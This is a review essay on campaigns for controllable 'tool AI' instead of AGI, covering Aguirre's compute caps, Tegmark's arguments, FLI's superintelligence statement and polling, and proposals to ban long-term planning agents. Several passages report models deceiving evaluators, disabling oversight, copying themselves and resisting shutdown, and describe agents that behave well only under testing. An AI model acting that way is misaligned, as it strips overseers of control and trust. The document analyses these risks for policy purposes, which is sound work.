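# Comprehensive AI Services and the campaigns for tool AI, 2023 to 2025

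## Aguirre's plan to close the gates to AGI and build tools instead

Anthony Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. In March 2025 he published "Keep the Future Human", a long essay asking governments to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and asking the industry to build controllable tools instead. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence as anything far beyond that. The essay's campaign page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, carries praise from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who summarizes the case as follows: building AGI is suicidal,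 people are doing it for the benefits, and the benefits are available without it.

### From a limit on computation to a program for tools

The first version of the argument dates from November 2023. In the September 2024 revision, *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) relied almost entirely on a legal ceiling on computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that he treated as the mark of AI competitive with ordinary people, used about 10^25 FLOP, and he estimated that running such a model at the pace of human thought would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. His worked example set the ceilings at 10^26 FLOP for training a model and 10^16 FLOP per second for running it. He wanted the speed limit because he thought nobody could stay meaningfully in the loop of a system that operates dramatically faster than a person.

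In 2024 Aguirre had already made much of his later argument for tools, including the claims that people had barely begun to use existing models and that narrow systems could be superhuman on small budgets. But he had no name for the systems he wanted beyond systems "inside the Gates", which defines them by a limit on their size and power and gives engineers little guidance on what to build.

In March 2025 Aguirre gave the name Tool AI to the tools he wanted built instead of AGI, and devoted a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* to them, "Engineering the future." The chapter's web edition opens with the demand that AI remain a human tool. The Future of Life Institute interviewed him on its podcast that month and listed "Tool AI instead of AGI" among the topics. Tool AI thus became his positive program with the third version, though he built it largely from older material. He wrote in his own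 name and described the institute's official position as compatible with his.

The policy also expanded. In a short public summary, *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) asked for hard limits on computing power, together with stronger liability and comprehensive safety standards. The limits rose tenfold for training (to 10^27 FLOP) and ten-thousandfold for operation (to 10^20 FLOP per second). The two operating limits do not measure quite the same thing, since the older one applied to a single neural network and the newer one to everything that feeds an output. Still, by Aguirre's 2024 estimate, 10^20 FLOP per second would run at least ten thousand copies of a GPT-4-class model at human pace. A limit that high restricts little beyond the size of the machine and cannot keep a system at a speed that people can follow.

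### Why a controllable AGI would not stay controlled

Aguirre writes that today's AI mostly feels like an empowering tool, since a person asks for the essay or image, then judges and improves the result. He argues that AGI would end this arrangement, and he concedes more to the developers at each step of the argument.

Developers can train current models to say acceptable things, and the models can learn what people care about, but nobody has a method, even in theory, that reliably makes them care. A competent agent with almost any goal also has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, much as companies seeking profit acquire political influence. Aguirre adds that under certain conditions, evaluators have already seen models deceive them, try to disable oversight and copy themselves to other locations.

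Even if someone solves this problem, Aguirre pointed out in 2024, a system cannot always be both obedient and benevolent, because people sometimes give harmful orders. A system that refused such orders might be good for the world, but people would not control it. People could also lose control of a system that obeyed every order. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. She would see good results without understanding how the staff had reached them. Their advice would be good so consistently that she would end up merely approving it, and if she hesitated, she would fall behind rivals who delegated faster. He connects the case with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics which states, roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom.

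Aguirre argues that even if one company or government built an AGI and kept it under control, every other power would see it as a threat to its own existence. Those powers, some of which have nuclear weapons, would try to obtain the system or destroy it. He finds only four ways for such a race to end: agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Winning would require a way to disarm everyone else without a war, and he knows of none. He therefore claims that AGI would absorb power, although its builders expect it to grant them power. "Control Inversion", a later essay that Keep the Future Human advertises, has the same thesis.

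The delegation argument is the hardest of these to answer, because progress in alignment would make systems more trustworthy and so lead people to delegate sooner. The argument about war is more speculative, because it assumes that rivals would recognize a decisive lead in time and would attack rather than bargain. Aguirre himself recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on large arms reductions once both understood that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he hopes for a similar realization about AGI.

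### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that powerful AI need not carry the most acute risks, which come from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. He bases his definition of tool AI and much of his legal scheme on that combination. The essay's last appendix gives working definitions of the three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight, or if somebody could easily adapt it to do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it performs at expert level at whatever it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

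By these standards, GPT-4 was strong only in generality. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is strong in intelligence but not in generality.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program | low | low | high |
| Self-driving car | high | low | high, if it drives at expert level |
| Passive question-answerer (an "oracle") | low | high | high |
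| Limited personal assistant | high | high | low |

AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but does nothing else, and Aguirre puts it among the least problematic systems. He describes the self-driving car only as narrow and autonomous. The entry for its intelligence follows from his definition, under which a car that matched an expert driver would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence. The question-answerer and the assistant each lack one property and would become AGIs if they gained it.

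Leaving out one of the three properties, autonomy, generality or intelligence, may offer limited protection. Aguirre admits in a note that pushing very hard on any of them tends to raise the others, and that it may be especially difficult to build an extremely general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily make autonomous. His 2024 forecasts support this. In a table of human abilities that language models lacked, he gave a 90 percent chance that agency would reach a high human level through a combination of known techniques. He remarked that a "wrapper", a program built around a language model, can make the model into an agent, and he warned against treating the abilities as independent. The later note suggests "myopic" systems with a limited capacity to plan, or oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. Both remedies would make the systems less useful, and he does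 not claim that either is known to work at high capability.

Aguirre's legal definitions do account for this problem. For purposes of liability, a passive system must be very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". That is sensible, but if a short wrapper can turn a brilliant question-answerer into an agent, then the question-answerer is not legally passive and falls within the dangerous intersection. The class of smart and general but passive systems, from which he expects some of the greatest benefits, could therefore include almost none of the most capable systems.

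Aguirre does not put it this way, but his argument about delegation applies equally to a machine that only talks. An executive can surrender her judgment to an adviser that takes no action, and in 2024 Aguirre dismissed the word "advice" as disingenuous when the adviser is far more powerful than the person advised. Low autonomy does not prevent this. A limit on how powerful such a system may become could still stop it, and that is the purpose of his caps on computation.

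### The four measures

Keep the Future Human presents the plan as four measures that are politically feasible and possible with today's technology, though Aguirre is a little more guarded about the politics in the essay itself and expects the work to be quite challenging in a short time. He says states must prohibit some developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general AI below that level. A prohibition needs precise definitions that inspectors can verify, and computation is almost the only thing in the field that they can count.

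**Accounting for computation.** The count starts from an output, such as an answer or an action, and works backward. It includes every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed that output. The computation of running the model therefore counts, and so does all the computation that went into training it and preparing its data. If another AI model generated some of the data, the count runs back through that model as well, and it stops only where a human being made a significant change to the input. Aguirre calls the total the Output Compute. The speed of operation is then the computation spent on the next output divided by the time between the two outputs:

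Inference Compute Rate = (increase in Output Compute) / (time between outputs)

For one network in steady use, that is roughly the speed of the chip cluster it runs on. Developers often "distill" a large model by training a small one on its outputs. The backward count keeps this from being a loophole by including the large model's computation in the small model's total. Fine-tuning also adds to the total, but trial models that people judged and discarded do not. The total depends a good deal on which human changes are significant enough to end the count, which the appendix does not specify.

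Standards bodies would write the detailed rules, beginning in the United States with NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Developers would have to report any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that reaching the second threshold takes about a thousand of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or about a hundred of the newer B200s, costing about five million dollars. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually attach cryptographic proofs to every output.

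Aguirre's plan would cap the total computation behind any output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. Both numbers are starting points that regulators could adjust. A cluster running at the maximum speed would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, to reach the maximum total, and the plan's two reporting thresholds have the same ratio. In the appendixes, Aguirre applies the 10^27 FLOP cap to training, which is a looser rule than capping all the computation behind an output. In March 2025, no trained system had reached 10^27 FLOP.

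Aguirre thinks states could enforce this because only a few firms design and make advanced chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and NVIDIA, AMD and Google are among the handful that design hardware around them. Features built into the chips could also enforce some limits. An overseer could locate a chip by timing how quickly it returns a signed message, since no signal travels faster than light and a reply within a few thousandths of a second means the chip is within a certain distance. Other controls would let chips connect only with approved partners, or would license a fixed amount of computation at a time, so that withholding the next license switches a model off.

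In the worked example in Appendix B, the US government would first ask companies to halt any training run above the cap. Within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and require chipmakers to build chips that need regular permission to run in clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. The United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing would then negotiate an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that did not join would lose access to high-end hardware. In the last stage, the agency itself would receive the chips' reports, and it could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if someone proved that it was safe to do so.

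Aguirre concedes that a computation cap would not be useful for very long if AI algorithms improve as fast as those for image recognition. He cites a finding that image-recognition programs have needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If that rate held for the most capable AI, developers would get the performance of a 10^27 FLOP model from 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half years, and the cap would have to fall tenfold in that time to remain as strict. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, because the rules would have to cover ever smaller clusters. His other two measures therefore have to be working before the caps lose their effect, perhaps in only a few years.

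Under Aguirre's plan, building or operating a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity and carry strict liability. Developers would answer for harm even if nobody proved fault, as keepers of wild animals do. Liability would also be joint and several, so every party responsible for the product would be liable, and they would have to settle their shares among themselves. Aguirre wants both rules because AI has long supply chains and nobody fully understands how it works, so an injured person could rarely trace the fault. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order dangerous work to stop.

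A developer faces only ordinary fault-based liability if its system qualifies for any one of several safe harbors. A system qualifies if it is weak (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks), or passive. It also qualifies if it falls under a computation threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which today would mean at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second. Finally, it qualifies if the developer shows that it is safe, secure and controllable, whatever its other properties. Credible estimates are enough for the computation threshold. Every other claim requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system's risks are acceptably low, which an agency or an accredited auditor must approve.

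Liability is attractive because it could take effect quickly. A legislature could clarify who pays for harm without first writing technical standards, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre hopes that companies facing this liability would not develop full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. However, he says that liability is not ultimately the right mechanism against large-scale risks to the public.

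For those risks, Aguirre wants a regulator, probably a new agency, to grant licenses based on safety cases and independent audits. Appendix D sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
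| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the bound, with proof of controllability, an off-switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

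AlphaGo falls in RT-1. The oracle and the personal assistant fall in RT-2, so two of Aguirre's example tools would face registration and outside audits even though each has a safe harbor from strict liability. Perhaps more surprisingly, AGI has its own tier, RT-3, with a route to approval, and only RT-4 is banned. The difference is small in practice for now, because an RT-3 developer must demonstrate things, such as alignment with human values, that Aguirre believes nobody knows how to achieve. But the plan bans superintelligence with a numerical limit and restricts AGI only through this burden of proof, so a regulator who accepted weak proofs would let AGI through.

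The tiers also need exceptions. An expert virology system might be narrow and passive enough for RT-1, but Aguirre says it should probably go in a higher tier because of what a user could do with it. He also includes models that anyone can download and modify, and says assessors should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

### What the tools are for, and what waiting would cost

Aguirre defines Tool AI as AI that is "a controllable tool for human use", rather than one that rivals or replaces people. A tool can still be dangerous under this definition, but in the way a chainsaw is rather than the way a pet tiger is. For him, control requires people to stay centrally involved and keep the key decisions. Wherever a system acts on its own, it also requires the developer to guarantee limits on what the system can do, state the probability of failure, and justify that number, ideally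 with a mathematical proof.

Within those bounds the tools can be very capable. Several AI models and ordinary programs can work together in a system whose parts people can inspect, so that only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. In a note on this idea, Aguirre refers to Comprehensive AI Services (the services model), Eric Drexler's 2019 picture of general intelligence as a growing set of AI services. Each service performs a task for a client, and developing new services is one of those tasks. A developer could also build a model that falls between narrow and general, using half of the available computation for broad training and the other half for a few specialties. The model would have superhuman skill in those specialties, supported by near-human general ability.

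Most of the benefits Aguirre promises are scientific and economic. He argues that physics does not need artificial physicists because it already has human ones, who would use better instruments if they had them, and that the same is true of medicine. AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth. He relies on modeling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it replaces workers entirely. Closing the gates to AGI would keep the economy in the stage where wages rise.

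Aguirre also suggests public uses, such as assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users, systems that trace a claim to its sources, and software that mediates disputes between large groups. He proposes that governments run an Apollo program instead of a Manhattan Project, with public money for secure chips, verified software and AI-assisted science.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. AlphaFold is a triumph, but predicting protein structure has a clear measure of success, and Aguirre himself observed in 2024 that machines excel where people can specify the task precisely. AlphaFold's success does not show that tools would do as well at the less definite parts of research, such as deciding which problem to work on. Webb's remark is an informed opinion about growth, but it does not cover what a world with AGI would gain in the same decades.

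Aguirre openly concedes that his plan has considerable drawbacks. He promises "(almost) everything humanity wants" in a heading, but says that immortality and a cure for every disease would take longer, which he calls a real cost. Composite systems may take more engineering than one enormous network. Even with the gates closed, large job losses are probable over a period of years, and he expects that societies will need some form of universal income or assets. Criminals could still use tools to make weapons, and companies could still use them to manipulate customers. His answer to whether people can manage all this is "a clear...maybe".

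In 2024 he went through the goals that people cite for superhuman AI and asked what delay would mean for each. Cures, longer lives and fusion energy are nearly pure gains, so the only question is whether having them sooner is worth the risk. Nanotechnology, designer organisms and mind uploading carry immense dangers of their own, and a society that received them all at once would have no rules or institutions ready. Superhuman advice and planning amount to machines telling people what to do. He also added power to the list, a motive he thought its makers had left out.

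Aguirre argues for waiting because humanity can build AGI later, once somebody knows how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. If it rushes and fails, there may be no second attempt. He applies the same reasoning to where to stop. Nobody knows which generation of systems will escape control, and a company that has spent a fortune on a dangerous system will face enormous pressure to use it, so he thinks the decision should be made before anyone builds one.

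This is a strong argument for anyone who shares his estimate of the danger. It is weaker for someone who thinks AGI would probably go well, and the exceptions implied by "almost" include everyone who dies in the meantime of something AGI might have cured. Aguirre puts no figure on either side of the comparison, which also assumes that rival countries wait together. A country that stopped alone would bear the delay and still be exposed to its rival's AGI, so he wants the United States and China each to conclude that superintelligence is against its own interest, and then to verify each other's restraint. His caps could not sustain the pause indefinitely, given his own figures for algorithmic progress, and he expects controls to become harder to maintain over the following decade. He leaves open a later decision to build a controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world, provided that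 people decide with a much better science of AI and after a discussion that includes more of humanity than a few companies.

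## Public campaigns for tools instead of superintelligence

Aguirre hoped that the United States and China would each give up AGI out of self-interest. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, had already made an argument based on the same hope in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024 (Tegmark, 2024). He disagreed with people in American security and technology circles who wanted to beat China to AGI, and argued that tool AI would serve the national interest better.

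### Tegmark's appeal to national self-interest

Tegmark was arguing against a strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, call the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, limit its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority. It would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Tegmark replied that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, while here both sides lose if either finishes.

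That conclusion depends on the premise that somebody will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. By AGI, Tegmark means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a definition he takes from the researcher Shane Legg. He thinks it hardly matters when AGI arrives if it arrives before the means to control it. He argued that most alignment work trains language models to avoid saying bad things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model connected to memory, databases, code compilers and other programs. He thought research on controlling such composite systems barely deserved to be called a field. Aguirre, by contrast, sees composite systems whose parts people can inspect as one of the safer ways to get general ability.

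Tegmark defined tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples included autonomous driving, customized education, better energy technology and medical research, for which he said tool AI had just won a Nobel Prize. He also included today's military AI, arguing that commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. That is a poor reason, since wanting control does not ensure it, and the companies building AGI do not want to lose control either.

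Aguirre sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and capability, but Tegmark makes controllability part of the definition of tool AI. AGI would therefore become tool AI once somebody learned to control it. Tegmark accepts this and sees it as an advantage, because a company that solved the control problem could then sell its AGI at a great profit. But a regulator using this definition would have to judge directly whether a system can be controlled, which is the hardest question.

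Tegmark argued that a ban could begin without a treaty. The United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own people, and they would have the same reason to adopt standards for AI. The rules would be light for the equivalent of a hammer and strict for the equivalent of fentanyl. AGI would not meet the standards because nobody can show how to control it, so it would be prohibited until someone could, like a drug that regulators have not yet approved. He wanted numerical guarantees, such as those for jet engines (a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour) and nuclear reactors (a meltdown risk below 0.0001 percent per year). For potentially uncontrollable AGI, the rules would cover development as well as sale, as they do for biological work that could start a pandemic.

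Once both countries had such rules, they would have reason to harmonize them and press the rest of the world to adopt them, so that companies could not move to places with weak governments. Tegmark thought both countries would end up far richer this way than either could by dominating the planet.

The argument for a domestic ban is good. If nobody can control AGI, a government that lets its own companies build it only adds a second way to lose, whether or not it can trust its rival. But a domestic ban doesn't protect a country from an AGI built abroad. The comparison with drugs fails here because a country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients, while an AGI that escaped control in one country would endanger all the others. It would also be hard to produce failure rates for AGI like those for engines and reactors. Engineers can measure how often engines fail because the world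 has survived past engine failures.

Tegmark's plan also depends on officials sharing his premise. An official who thinks her country's laboratories have a fair chance of controlling AGI, and who fears a Chinese victory more than a loss of control, still has a reason to race. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* commented that the crux was whether loss of control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarianism. Another objected that the winning move is to agree, which is different from not playing. Tegmark's plan does lead to an agreement, but only after two governments have separately reached the same technical judgment.

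Tegmark took the argument to a wider audience at the Web Summit in Lisbon on November 12, 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and promised an inspiring future with tool AI. "Unnecessary" is the boldest of the three claims, because it is true only if tools can deliver nearly everything that people want from AGI. Tegmark supports it with a list of promising uses, which doesn't show how much of this tools could deliver.

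### A scenario for 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit whose Existential Hope program explores good outcomes from new technology, published *AI Pathways* in August 2025 (Foresight Institute, 2025). In it, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers describe two scenarios of the world up to 2035. Societies rely on tool AI in the first scenario, while the second follows "d/acc", a program of decentralized and defensive technology.

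Petrini and Erkers describe tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed progress without replacing human judgment. In their account, its builders avoid "too much general or agentic intelligence", and they ask what would happen if people chose to "scale tools, not agents". They therefore limit two of Aguirre's three properties and let capability grow. They also allow some agency, since they exclude only "too much", but they don't specify how much is acceptable.

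The scenarios draw on interviews with experts and were revised over several rounds of comments. Thirteen people contributed to the tool scenario, including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, but their contributions do not imply endorsement. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* (2025) calls the scenarios "not predictions or endorsements" and offers them as starting points for criticism. Each is meant to be plausible if certain conditions hold.

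In the scenario, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens as "universal basic capital", but poverty remains a problem. A world that needs such funds has automated a lot of work, so limiting the agency of AI does not by itself protect wages, and Aguirre expects much the same.

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader commenting on the Foresight Institute's launch post found this surprising, because only one vote in 39 had gone to banning AI agents in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do good efficiently. A project member replied that the experts saw tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted differently to a future locked in forever. On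 this reading, society would first absorb the tools and build institutions that could handle AGI, and people could still build AGI later.

Aguirre and Tegmark allow for the same possibility, so the experts' answer fits their position well. But it is weak evidence of wider agreement, because there were few contributors, the project chose them, and a person can prefer a world of tools without wanting the law to forbid agents.

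The project also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting site, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions that anyone can forecast. A $5,000 prize went to the eight people who wrote the most useful comments, so the contest could reward good reasoning about the scenarios before the outcomes were known. The contest ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030. They give the project a set of claims that can turn out wrong on a known date, which Tegmark's essay lacks.

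The project had close ties to the Future of Life Institute from the start. Aguirre appears in the project's list of contributors under both Metaculus and the institute, and Foresight recorded a podcast in which he tested the tool scenario for weak points in its incentives and treatment of liability. Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed, and ways of combining the two scenarios, on the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*. Foresight's work therefore adds detail to the case for tools, but it is hardly an independent assessment of that case.

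### The Statement on Superintelligence

Two months after Foresight's launch, the Future of Life Institute reduced its request to a single sentence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22.

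The preamble begins by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". It then says that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence within about ten years, meaning systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. The institute says the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence.

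The Statement mentions tools only in this preamble. Its demand does not define a tool, mention autonomy or generality, or commit anyone to building tools instead. The demand is also narrower than what Tegmark and Aguirre had asked for. Both wanted to stop AGI, which by their definitions need only match people. A company could comply with the Statement and still build a machine that does everything about as well as a human expert.

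The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026 edition), presents the signatories as calling instead for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in health, energy, education and other fields. It also defines superintelligence more loosely than the Statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would bring the ban into force sooner.

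The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025), published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and put their number at more than 50,000. The Statement's page has since shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō.

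The signatories' comments in the press release suggest that they agree on less than the Statement's single sentence implies. Bengio wants scientists to work out how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he sees the ban as a stage on the way there. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence completely unnecessary and prefers controllable tools that help people today. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore is closest to Aguirre because he contrasts powerful tools with "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement is compatible with all these views because it sets conditions for superintelligence without settling whether it is desirable. That breadth gives the signatures political weight, but the 71,390 signatories don't necessarily support tool AI.

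### What the polling measured

With the Statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults by the firm Bryson Gillette. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), it interviewed respondents online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It weighted the sample to match the population and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", defined as autonomous systems that independently pursue complex goals and match skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. This definition is very close to Aguirre's definition of AGI. They then read a description of "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Both descriptions included the controversy between proponents who expect benefits and critics who warn of risks. The second also included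 the claim that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks.

The answers on how companies should develop each kind of AI fell into four groups. The 34 percent figure is the published total of 64 percent minus the 30 percent who chose "never".

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after proof that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
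| Ambiguous, in the firm's classification | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines the first two rows for superhuman AI into its headline figure of 64 percent. On a separate question, 64 percent of respondents also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Seventy-three percent favored "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.

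The institute also says that only 5 percent support the status quo. Those 5 percent chose development "as quickly as possible", which is a strong description of present practice. A fairer count would add the respondents content with normal business processes, bringing the share to about 16 percent. (Bryson Gillette's own summary puts this group at just under one in ten for expert-level AI, but the figure in the detailed results is 17 percent.) Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He can reach 95 percent only by counting everyone who did not ask for maximum speed, including people who were unsure.

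Even without that inflation, a majority wants superhuman AI stopped or delayed, and a separate poll also found majority support for a pause. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,509 adults. It asked about temporarily pausing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. About 67 percent favored the pause and 16 percent opposed it. Verasight paid for the survey itself and finished it in early August, well before the Statement. The question mentioned that "some experts" had proposed a pause and gave no argument against one, which may have raised support a little.

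The institute emphasizes the finding that better-informed people are warier. Bryson Gillette found that 72 percent of respondents with high knowledge scores opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. But respondents earned those scores partly by knowing that AI can already deceive people and take steps to prevent its own shutdown, facts that are likely to worry people who know them. By contrast, 52 percent of respondents who work in AI and machine learning supported unrestricted development.

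The poll has a larger gap on the argument about tools, because none of the published results come from a question that offered tools as an alternative. Respondents judged the benefits of advanced AI as reasons to build it, and 83 percent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Tegmark and Aguirre would answer that tools can find the cures, and respondents may agree. The poll is decent evidence that Americans want caution, but it doesn't show whether they would accept tools as a substitute if that meant waiting longer for some of the cures.

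### From superintelligence to "replacements"

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute began asking for measures closer to ordinary legislation. In February it launched Protect What's Human, a national campaign for federal and state AI safety rules, with a budget of several million dollars. In March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued shared principles for a "pro-human" movement. The same month, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

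A companion app can harm a lonely teenager without being highly autonomous or better than people at anything, so the institute was now campaigning against harms from systems that Aguirre's scheme would class as relatively mild. This is consistent with what he and Tegmark had written, since both expected tools to need regulation. But it gives the public a different picture of the problem, in which some of the danger comes from products already on sale.

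The institute still promotes tools, but it now often contrasts them with AI replacements. In May 2026 it released a podcast episode with Aguirre, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). He argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. The episode has separate chapters on "pro-human tool AI" and "agents and accountability", so he still treats autonomous action as a distinct problem.

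"Replacement" is an easier word to campaign with than "agent" because people can picture losing a job or a friend to a machine. The two words also cover different systems. A translation program with almost no autonomy can put a translator out of work, while an agent that books hotels may act alone for an hour without replacing anyone. A law against replacements would have to be based on how a system affects the people around it, which depends as much on the employer who buys the system as on the company that built it.

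## Proposals to restrict autonomous and unbounded systems by law

Other authors have based their rules on how an AI system works instead of on its effects. Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 each single out a different property: long-range planning, abilities that nobody can bound in advance, the freedom to write and run new code, and the pursuit of goals. These properties overlap only partly, so the proposals would stop different systems. Two would impose outright legal bans, backed by reporting duties or licenses, while the other two are mostly guidance for developers on what to build.

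### Planning agents that nobody can test safely

In April 2024 *Science* published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short policy article by five researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article is about "long-term planning agents", systems that choose among plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period.

The argument in the *Science* article starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its supervisors can switch it off or change its reward, and either step could reduce what it collects later. A capable system that plans far ahead therefore has an incentive to deceive its supervisors and remove their control over it if it gets the chance. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne studied the extreme case in 2022.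 According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, they found that the best way to maximize reward, where feasible, is to take over the reward mechanism and stay in operation. The *Science* article attributes the same incentive to long-term planning agents in general, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them.

An evaluator could test whether such an agent would escape human control by giving it a real opportunity to do so, but might then lose control of it during the test. Without a real opportunity, an agent capable enough to notice this may behave well, so the good result proves little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent.

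A license that depends on passing tests would then be worthless, so Cohen and colleagues propose to intervene earlier. They argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The legal means they name are mandatory reporting and production controls. Aguirre's scheme is more permissive on this point because AGI could still be approved through a safety case.

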